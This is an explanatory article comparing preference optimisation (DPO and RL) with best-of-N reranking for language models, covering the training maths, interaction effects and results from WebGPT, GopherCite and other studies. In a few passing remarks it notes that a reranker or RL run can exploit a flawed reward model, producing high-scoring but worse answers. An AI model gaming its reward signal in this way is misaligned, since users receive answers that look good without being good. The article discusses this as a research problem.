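# Preference Optimisation and Best-of-N Reranking: Do Their Gains Add Up or Overlap?

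## The methods, and what it means for their gains to add up

Preference optimisation and best-of-N reranking are two ways to improve the answers of a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. In preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and adjust the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Best-of-N reranking does not change the weights. The system writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

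Each method works on its own, but what a developer gains from using both is much less clear. Preference optimisation costs money once, during training, while reranking costs money at every query. If reranking a model trained only on example answers delivers most of the combined gain, preference training may not be worth the trouble. If the two gains add up, a developer who can afford both methods should use both. Published experiments reach different conclusions, partly because they use the same name for different measurements, so the terms need careful definition.

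### From imitation to preferences

Both methods usually start from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, gathers prompts with good example answers, and trains the model to imitate them. Write x for the prompt, y for the example answer, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. The SFT loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

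$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the examples. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains, this is the same loss that developers use in pretraining. They change the data, and they mask the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to write users' questions.

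Comparisons supply examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because a labeller can recognise the better of two summaries without being able to write a good one.

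Most of this work turns the verdicts into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

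Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one unit wins 73% of comparisons, by two units 88%, and by three units 95%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so "reward units" and "log-odds" mean the same thing here. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

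A reward model is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it gives an answer a single score. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), a loss that falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. The older way to use a reward model in training is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights to maximise

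$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model, and β controls the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best possible model under this objective is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

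$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two answers under the two models. Write Δ(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. The loss is then

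$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Δ measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model, however common it was to begin with. At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 for both answers and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69.

The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, a gap of 5. With β = 0.1, this gap counts as a lead of 0.5 reward units, the loss is 0.47, and there is still considerable pressure to widen the gap. With β = 0.5, the same gap counts as 2.5 units, the loss is 0.08, and the pressure has almost gone.

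Unlike SFT, DPO controls only the relative probability of two answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the DPO loss can reach zero while the preferred answer has probability 0.2, the rejected answer 0, and a third answer, absent from the pair, 0.8. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the preferred answer has probability 1. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one's by more. It is hard to predict which other answers become more probable as a result.

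How much DPO adds to SFT varies with the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, found that further SFT on the preferred answers alone made the model worse on every evaluation. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weaker model's answer, gave strong gains, which therefore came from the contrast between the answers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found much less benefit when it compared training schedules on paraphrase detection, a yes-or-no task. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. The preference pairs in that task carried nearly the same information as the labels, so DPO could add little. An experiment on combining DPO with reranking needs a setting where DPO improves on SFT.

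### Reranking at test time

Best-of-N reranking takes a prompt x, a language model π, the number N of responses to sample from π, and a reward model r to select the response with the highest reward.

1. Sample N answers y₁, …, y_N from π(· | x), with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each one with the selector, giving r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_N).
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

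With N = 1 the procedure is ordinary sampling, which needs one answer and no selector. For larger N, each query requires generating N answers and running the selector N times. Rafailov and colleagues, who tested values up to N = 128 in a dialogue experiment, called the method computationally impractical even for moderate N. The need to reduce this computation has prompted work, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) summarises, on training a model to match the output of best-of-N with a single sample. Even so, Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. He also distinguishes best-of-N, which gives the winning answer to the user without changing the model, from rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the model on the winning answers.

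Best-of-N reranking only needs something to sample from, so it works on top of almost any model. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes this point about models trained with either PPO or DPO. It also warns that if the selector has flaws, a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit them, and the top-scoring answer can be worse than a typical one.

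The formula for π* above gives a reason to expect some overlap. DPO, when it works as intended, shifts the SFT model's probability towards high-reward answers. Reranking samples answers from the SFT model and keeps one with a high reward. Both change the SFT model's output in roughly the same way, DPO during training and reranking at each query, so reranking may add less after DPO.

### Four cells and one subtraction

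Settling the matter takes an experiment with four cells: the SFT model and the DPO model, each with and without reranking. The prompts, the selector, N and the sampling settings have to be the same wherever they apply. Let each name stand for the average quality of that system's answers. The interaction is then

$$\big(\text{DPO with reranking} - \text{SFT with reranking}\big) - \big(\text{DPO} - \text{SFT}\big)$$

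The left bracket is DPO's gain with reranking, and the right bracket is its gain without reranking. If the interaction is zero, the gains add up. If it is negative, they overlap, and if it is positive, each method makes the other more useful. Rearranging the terms shows that the interaction also equals reranking's gain on the DPO model minus its gain on the SFT model, so it does not depend on which method is treated as the addition.

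Clinical researchers use the same arithmetic to test two drugs in one trial. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) define the interaction as the response rate with both treatments, minus the rate with each treatment alone, plus the rate with neither. A study that omits any of these four combinations therefore cannot estimate the interaction. In the main results of the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues report SFT, DPO, and best-of-N applied to a supervised model, but not best-of-N applied to the DPO model. An earlier study that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), tested all four combinations. It found that the RL-trained model had a clear advantage over SFT without reranking, but a less clear one when both models used reranking.

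The invented results below show three possible outcomes of such an experiment. An independent judge scores quality in reward units, with the SFT model at zero. In all three outcomes, DPO alone gains 1.0 and reranking alone gains 1.5.

| Case | SFT | DPO | SFT with reranking | DPO with reranking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | (2.5 − 1.5) − (1.0 − 0) = 0 |
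| Overlapping | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | (1.8 − 1.5) − (1.0 − 0) = −0.7 |
| Harmful | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | (1.2 − 1.5) − (1.0 − 0) = −1.3 |

In the additive case, DPO adds a full unit whether or not the system reranks. In the overlapping case, DPO adds only 0.3 to a system that reranks, because reranking already provides most of the same gain. In the harmful case, a developer who reranks would have done better to skip DPO, even though it improved the model's single answers. This can happen if, for example, DPO makes the samples so alike that the selector has little to choose from. The interaction is negative in both the overlapping and the harmful case, so a developer can't use its sign alone to decide whether to keep the preference training and has to look at the left bracket by itself.

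People often confuse whether reranking improves a DPO model with whether DPO improves a reranked model. The first question requires comparing DPO with reranking to DPO alone. In the table, reranking improves the DPO model every time, by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2 units, even in the case where DPO did damage. This is expected, because a selector with any skill will usually pick something better than a random draw from the same model. The second question requires comparing DPO with reranking to SFT with reranking, and the differences are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.3 units. Only this second comparison tests whether preference training is still worth having once a developer has decided to rerank. A report that "DPO plus best-of-N beats DPO" therefore shows that the selector works, but not whether the DPO stage was needed.

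### The answer depends on the scale

The invented results are in reward units, but real experiments rarely report those. They report win rates instead. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers a system's answer to a fixed opponent's. It cannot go above 100%, so a system that already wins nearly every comparison has almost no room to show further improvement.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the additive case from the table, where DPO adds exactly one unit with or without reranking, into win rates. Only the opponent changes from row to row.

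| Opponent's score | SFT | DPO | SFT with reranking | DPO with reranking | DPO's gain without reranking | DPO's gain with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 88.1% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 7.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 1.25 (middling) | 22.3% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 77.7% | 21.5 points | 21.5 points |
| 4.5 (strong) | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2 points |

Against the weak opponent, three quarters of DPO's benefit seems to disappear once the system reranks, so a reader would conclude that the methods overlap. Against the strong opponent, the methods seem to reinforce each other, even though the four systems and their answers are identical in every row.

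This crowding occurs in practice. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 22 systems on 750 prompts, using each system in turn as the fixed opponent. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other system on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other systems compared with one another. Rankings were most accurate with an opponent from the middle of the field and least accurate with one from the top or bottom. The size of the problem varies from study to study. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, which leaves plenty of room for a higher win rate.

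Statisticians have long known that an interaction can appear on one scale and disappear on another. Walter and Belo make the strong claim that the absence of an interaction on one scale directly implies an interaction on another. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, illustrate this with a memory experiment in which waiting longer lowers recall by 0.30 after light study and by 0.16 after heavy study. These figures suggest that heavy study slows forgetting, but they can also arise when both groups lose the same amount of underlying memory strength, if recall is a curved function of strength.

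Log-odds are the better default scale for judging whether two gains add. The Bradley–Terry model, the reward model and the DPO loss all operate on this scale, and it has no ceiling. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends it for outcomes between 0 and 1 for similar reasons, and advises researchers who are unsure of the right scale to report results on two or more. Percentage points are suitable when a company wants to know how many more of its users would prefer its answer to a particular competitor's, though the result applies only to that competitor.

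Even log-odds can misstate a system's lead, because a published win rate is an average over prompts, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. If a system leads its opponent by 4 log-odds units on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, it wins 74% of the time overall. Converting that win rate to log-odds gives a lead of about 1 unit, but the true average lead is 2. Judges' preferences also don't always fit the Bradley–Terry model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite evidence that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, in which case no single set of scores can describe its preferences exactly.

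A reversal of direction is much harder to explain away. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, studied statistical interactions between people's genes and their sex across 32 human traits. About 23% of the significant interactions disappeared when the researchers took logarithms of the trait. But an interaction in which a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another survives every transformation that keeps the order of the values, because no such transformation can turn a loss into a gain. The harmful case above has this form. If DPO raises average quality without reranking but lowers the win rate with reranking, against the same opponent, changing the units of the win rate will not turn that loss into a gain. A finding that the gains merely overlap can depend on the opponent and the scale, so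 readers need to know which were used.

The judge can instead compare the two reranked systems directly, prompt by prompt, which removes the need for a fixed opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a fixed outside opponent when a natural baseline exists, and here that baseline is the reranked SFT model. With the invented scores, DPO without reranking would beat SFT without reranking on 73% of prompts in all three cases. When both are reranked, DPO would win on 73% of prompts in the additive case, 57% in the overlapping case and 43% in the harmful case.

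## The case that reranking alone captures most of the gain

Some developers who tried both methods kept only the reranking. They think preference training adds little once a system uses reranking, because the selector can find answers among the SFT model's samples that are about as good as those training would have produced. They therefore expect the gain from preference training to be close to zero when both models use reranking. Their case is partly mathematical, since selection shifts a model's output towards higher scores very efficiently. The rest comes from experiments, few of which measured all four cells.

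### How far selection can go

Suppose one system reranks N answers from a model, while a rival takes a single answer from the same model. Together they have made N + 1 independent draws from one distribution. If no two answers have the same score, each draw is equally likely to be the best, and N of them belong to the system that reranks. Under the selector's own scores, the reranked answer therefore wins with probability

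$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any selector, even a poor one. A selector that always picked the longest answer would win just as often if length were also the measure of quality.

The same reasoning gives the full distribution of reranked answers. An answer's percentile, u, is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density at u is N u^(N−1). Reranking therefore multiplies each answer's probability by N u^(N−1). With N = 4, the model's best answers become four times as likely and its median answers half as likely.

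The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that reranking returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The table gives values for several N. KL is in nats (natural-logarithm units), and the last column assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

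| N | Win rate against one draw | KL from the original model | Average score above a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 standard deviations |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 standard deviations |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 standard deviations |

Both formulas are exact if answers never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Otherwise they are upper bounds. Many earlier papers treated the KL formula as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, reranking returns the better output almost every time. The KL can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and the win rate can never exceed 75% if ties count as half a win, but the KL formula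 grows without limit.

The difference hardly matters for long, open-ended answers, because a model almost never writes the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error in the KL formula is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If N = 64 and no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats. The formula greatly overestimates the KL for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the samples are mostly repeats and reranking has few distinct answers to choose from.

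### What the optimality results cover

By the formula for π* in the previous section, ideal DPO multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Reranking multiplies them by N u^(N−1), where u is the percentile of the response's reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the factor with the highest win rate against the original model for a given KL is exp(cu), which uses the percentile in place of the raw reward, with c set by the permitted KL. Best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum at every N. The gap is widest at N = 2, where reranking wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum with the same KL wins about 67.6%.

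So no training method can do much better than reranking without moving the model further from where it started. The proof assumes that answers have a continuous distribution, that no two share a reward, and that the reward used to select answers is the true one. It considers only distance from the original model, not the computation needed to write N answers. It also doesn't limit how well a trained model can do if it moves further.

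Gui and colleagues also compared the methods on dialogue and summarisation using Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth and used it to relabel the preference pairs, so DPO and the selector used the same signal. Best-of-8 reached a high win rate with little change in answer length. DPO could reach win rates comparable to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-N, but only at settings that changed the model a great deal, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length. This setup favours reranking as much as possible, because the reward model that selected the answers also defined which answers were better.

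Real selectors make mistakes, and theorists disagree about how much this matters. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-N falls short of a good comparison model by at least about 0.17 × ε × √N in expected true reward, where ε is the typical size of the reward model's error. Quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that expected reward is the wrong target when people supply only comparisons. They measure a selector's error by how often it misorders a pair of answers, and success by win rate. By these measures best-of-N is optimal, provided the developer tunes N, because too large an N still leads to over-optimisation. Their result compares best-of-N with other ways of choosing among samples from a fixed model, so it does not settle whether changing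 the model first would help.

The percentile argument also applies to that question. If preference training makes one answer from the trained model equivalent to the best of 4 from the SFT model, then the best of 16 from the trained model is equivalent to the best of 64 from the SFT model. Against the best of 16 from the SFT model, the trained model wins 80% of the time, because it has the equivalent of 64 of the 80 total SFT draws. It also wins 80% of the time when neither system reranks.

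Ideal training and ideal reranking therefore add up exactly in log-odds, but their gains in average score partly overlap. The table above shows a gain of 1.03 standard deviations from 1 draw to 4, but only about 0.58 from 16 draws to 64, so the same training is worth roughly half as much to a system that already reranks 16 answers. These diminishing returns support a weaker version of the position. Preference training would add almost nothing after reranking only if there were problems that the ideal case leaves out, such as errors in the selector or a trained model whose samples are too similar.

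### WebGPT

The first direct test was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited its quotations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained models of three sizes to imitate them (SFT, which they called behaviour cloning). They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained reward models on roughly 16,000 of these. They used the reward model to train the SFT model further by reinforcement learning (RL), using PPO with a KL penalty, and separately to rerank 4, 16 or 64 answers from the SFT model. They could also rerank answers from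 the RL model, which allowed them to compare SFT and RL, each with and without reranking.

For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best of 64 SFT answers to a single SFT answer 68% of the time, and a single RL answer to a single SFT answer 58% of the time. In log-odds, these leads are 0.75 and 0.32, so RL alone gained less than half as much as reranking. RL's advantage largely disappeared when both models' answers were reranked. Nakano and colleagues write that combining RL with best-of-N, which they call rejection sampling, "fails to offer much benefit over rejection sampling alone".

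They therefore left RL out of their main evaluations. The system they presented as their best combined the SFT model with a selector, and the model that wrote the answers had no preference training. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the people it imitates, so the selector contributed a great deal to these results.

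The 68% is still far below the 98.5% that the N/(N+1) formula gives for 64 samples. The formula describes how often the selector would prefer its own choice, but here people were judging. Their rankings only partly matched the selector's, and two labellers gave the same verdict on only 73% of comparisons. Human judges will therefore see a much smaller gain from reranking than the formula suggests, which leaves more room for training to add something.

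Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why reranking beat RL. Making 64 attempts uses more computation per question, which may itself improve the answers. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes many attempts can visit many more sites and then evaluate what it found. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT and reranked models, so it may have been harder to exploit through reranking than through RL. RL also needs careful tuning, unlike reranking. Some of these reasons are specific to the project. A chatbot that doesn't browse gets no benefit from visiting more sites, and a team could make the reward model more reliable on RL answers by collecting comparisons between them.

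The researchers give two possible reasons why combining RL with reranking failed. Both methods optimise against the same reward model, so they exploit the same mistakes. RL also reduces the variety of the model's answers, so the selector has less to choose from. The researchers did not run experiments that would separate these explanations, such as reranking the RL model's answers with a selector trained on different comparisons.

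The KL figures fit the view that RL gained little for how far it moved the model. The team stopped training the 175-billion-parameter RL model when it was about 12 nats from the SFT model, measured over a whole browsing session. By the formula above, best-of-64 moves at most 3.17 nats, and reranking would need more than 400,000 samples to move 12. The RL model moved almost four times as far as best-of-64 for less than half the gain. An ideal method at 12 nats would have won nearly every comparison under the reward model's scores, so either the training fell well short of the ideal or the higher scores did not reflect better answers.

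The paper's team used human evaluations and reward-model scores to tune the SFT model's sampling temperature and the number of passes over the demonstrations. This tuning "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between the SFT model and the RL model. The best stopping point for SFT usually came after the loss on held-out demonstrations had reached its minimum, so stopping at the minimum would have given a weaker baseline. Without this tuning, the team would have credited RL with a gain that better SFT could supply. A study that tunes DPO carefully but doesn't tune the SFT model will overstate what preference training adds, with or without reranking.

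Nakano and colleagues proposed changing the RL objective to reward performance after reranking. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this for tasks where a program can check the answer. On these tasks, combining reranking with RL under the usual objective did worse than reranking alone when N was large, which motivated the change. This is a stronger result than WebGPT's.

### The same test with DPO

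WebGPT used RL, but *Adaptive Test Time Compute for RL Fine Tuning*, a Stanford student project by Chen, Luo and Wattal, fills in the four cells with DPO. The project trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, first with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. For reranking, it sampled N = 3 responses at a temperature of 0.7 and used Nemotron-70B, a much larger reward model from Nvidia, to select one. It reported the average Nemotron score, where less negative is better.

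| Model | Single answer | Best of 3 | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before SFT | −25.96 | −20.35 | 5.61 |
| SFT | −25.76 | −20.74 | 5.02 |
| DPO | −23.375 | −20.25 | 3.125 |
| DPO's gain over SFT | 2.385 | 0.49 | |

DPO adds about 2.4 points to a system that returns a single answer and about 0.5 to one that reranks, an interaction of about −1.9. Going from SFT with a single answer to DPO with reranking gains 5.51 points in total, and reranking the SFT model captures 5.02 of them, or 91%. Taken at face value, these results fit the view that reranking alone captures most of the gain. They show the same pattern as the invented "overlapping" case in the previous section.

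These figures are weak evidence, however, because they come from an unreviewed course project that uses the same reward model to select and score the answers. Whenever Nemotron overrates one of the three samples, reranking picks it and the average score rises, whether or not a person would like the answer. This inflates the gain from reranking relative to the gain from DPO, and therefore the 91%.

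The report's figures also conflict. In the abstract, the best-of-N scores are −0.86 for the base model, −0.77 for SFT and −0.58 for DPO. Different units cannot explain the mismatch with the table, because SFT is better than the base model in the abstract but worse in the table. The text gives reranking gains of 3.70 to 6.28 points, while the table implies gains of 3.1 to 5.6.

The base model's row is another reason for caution. With reranking, a model that had never learned to follow instructions came within 0.1 points of the DPO model and beat the SFT model by 0.39. Differences of half a point in this table are more likely to be noise than evidence that three samples and a good selector make nearly all training unnecessary. The table does not give the number of prompts, but every score in the DPO column is a multiple of one-eighth, allowing for rounding, and so are the individual scores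 printed in the report. Averages over dozens of prompts would rarely all be multiples of one-eighth, so the column may average very few prompts. Chen and colleagues call their gains "indicative rather than definitive" and say that noisy preference pairs and small batches made DPO unstable.

A larger recent experiment with DPO offers indirect support. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to solve logic problems with the help of an automated solver, so a machine can check the answers. At 4 billion parameters, there were 7,213 problems that the SFT and DPO models each solved at least once. DPO solved another 25 that SFT never did, and SFT solved 8 that DPO never did. A model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once, is the upper limit on what reranking its answers can achieve. Even with a perfect selector, DPO would therefore have solved only 17 more problems than SFT. DPO's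 main benefit was reliability. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points.

This is close to what the position predicts, but a very different result was hardly possible. The paper's breakdown adds up to 7,254 problems, so the 4-billion-parameter SFT model seems to have missed only 33, and DPO solved 25 of those. Coverage could differ more on harder problems. Most selectors are also imperfect, and an imperfect selector does better when more of the candidate answers are correct, so DPO's gain in reliability could remain after reranking even where coverage stays the same.

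### Objections to relying on WebGPT

WebGPT is the strongest remaining evidence for this position, because people judged its answers and it reported results for the combined system. However, it trained with RL rather than DPO. RL could exploit the mistakes of the same reward model that later reranked the answers, whereas DPO does not train against that model. DPO may still overlap with reranking if it and the reward model learn from the same comparisons, but WebGPT did not test this.

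A successful training run can also stay ahead of reranking even when N is very large. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used RL to improve models that draw pictures by writing code, and recorded the best score among N samples at various stages of training. Later versions of the model beat an early one, which had already had 30 steps of RL, at every N tested, though by less as N grew. If the trends held beyond the tested range, the early version would need between a million and a hundred million samples to catch up. For mathematics, the paper cites earlier work that put the crossing point at only 100 to 1,000 samples. How far reranking can replace training therefore depends heavily on the task and on how well the training went.

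WebGPT's RL training may not have gone well. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations sparingly because they were noisy and expensive, and compared only "a couple of different" KL limits for the largest model. They stopped its RL training after 18 rounds of PPO, each of which could take hours. The RL model beat the SFT model by only 58% to 42% without reranking, so even if the gains had added perfectly, it would have won only 58% of comparisons when both models used reranking. A better-tuned run or a later algorithm might have widened that margin, and GopherCite, the 2022 system that answers with verified quotes, had a clearer RL gain before reranking. The WebGPT result is good evidence that this RL model was not worth adding to best-of-64, but a stronger preference-trained model could have been.

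## The case that preference training and reranking complement each other

Developers who use both methods point out that a selector can only pick from the answers the model writes, so if all 16 samples are bad, the user gets a bad answer. Preference training makes good answers more common among the samples, and the selector can then discard the bad ones that remain. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a reward model benchmark, takes a similar view. It notes that researchers often treat best-of-N as a baseline for preference training to beat, and argues that the method is better seen as a way to use more computation at test time.

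"Complementary" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that preference training still improves a system that reranks. The stronger claim is that using both methods gains at least as much as the sum of their separate gains. A developer who already reranks needs only the weaker claim to be true, provided the improvement is large enough to justify the cost of training.

### When good answers are rare

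Suppose each sample has the same independent chance p of being good, and the selector always recognises a good answer. The system then succeeds if at least one of its N samples is good, which has probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The value of training to a system that reranks depends heavily on how common good answers were to begin with.

| Chance that one sample is good, before and after training | Training's gain with a single answer | Success with the best of 16, before and after training | Training's gain with the best of 16 |
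|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 5% | 4.9 points | 1.6% → 56.0% | 54.4 points |
| 5% → 10% | 5 points | 56.0% → 81.5% | 25.5 points |
| 30% → 50% | 20 points | 99.7% → 100.0% | 0.3 points |

In the first row, the SFT model almost never writes a good answer, so reranking achieves little until training improves the samples. In the last row, reranking already succeeds nearly every time, so training can add almost nothing. The contrast should be less extreme in practice, because most real prompt sets contain both kinds of prompt and real selectors make mistakes.

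Something similar happens when developers select answers during training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared DPO alone with fine-tuning by rejection sampling followed by DPO. A weak 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.0% to 37.1% with DPO alone and to 42.8% with both stages. A much stronger 27-billion-parameter model went from 79.0% to 78.8% with DPO alone and to 79.6% with both. Adding rejection sampling to DPO raised the score by 5.7 points for the weak model and 0.8 for the strong one. The selection changed the model's weights, so this is only an analogy for reranking, but combining the two methods did help more where good answers were scarcer.

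Reinforcement learning (RL) also depends on the answers a model can already produce. *Olmo 3* applied the same final stage of RL to its SFT model and its DPO model. The SFT model never scored higher afterwards, but it nearly caught up on some tests, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. DPO's advantage therefore mostly remained after RL, though it sometimes shrank.

Reranking uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while RL also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can be worse for RL than a less accurate one. Reranking with a reward model that orders answers well may therefore bring gains that RL against the same scores did not.

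### Human ratings of answers with quotes

The fullest test with human raters is DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The system answers a question and supports its answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. It sends the question to Google Search and gives a 280-billion-parameter language model one of the resulting pages at a time, moving through the pages as it samples more answers.

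Three people rated whether each answer was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The results below give the share of questions on which a majority found the answer both supported and plausible.

The team trained the SFT model on answers that raters had marked as supported and plausible, so even this baseline had learned from human judgements. They stopped after only 60 training steps, partly to keep the samples varied. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers and used it for both RL and reranking.

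On 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, raters approved 50.4% of single answers from the SFT model and 60.9% from the RL model. When the system picked the best of 64 answers, they approved 80.0% of the SFT model's answers and 74.8% of the RL model's. RL raised approval by 10.5 points without reranking but lowered it by 5.2 points with reranking, an interaction of −15.7 points. This matches the pattern of the invented "harmful" case in the first section.

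The result was very different on 121 questions from ELI5, which call for longer explanations. Raters approved 36.4% of single SFT answers and 46.3% of single RL answers. Reranking raised approval to 57.9% for SFT and 66.9% for RL. RL's advantage over SFT was 9.9 points without reranking and 9.0 with it, so the gains almost added up, with an interaction of −0.9 points. RL with reranking was the best system on ELI5, whereas SFT with reranking was the best on Natural Questions.

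The reranked ELI5 figures use different numbers of samples, 64 for SFT and 16 for RL. The team reported the RL model at 16 samples because it did best there. RL beat SFT on ELI5 at every number of samples they tried, so the mismatch did not create its advantage. But choosing the best number on the same questions used for the final result probably makes that advantage look larger.

The paper also compares the two models when each has 64 answers reranked. Raters chose between each system's answer and a highly rated Reddit answer to the same ELI5 question. They preferred the SFT system's answer 41.7% of the time and the RL system's 42.9%, a difference of only 1.2 points. In the equivalent test on Natural Questions, which used the dataset's reference answers, they preferred the SFT system's answer 49.5% of the time and the RL system's 44.1%.

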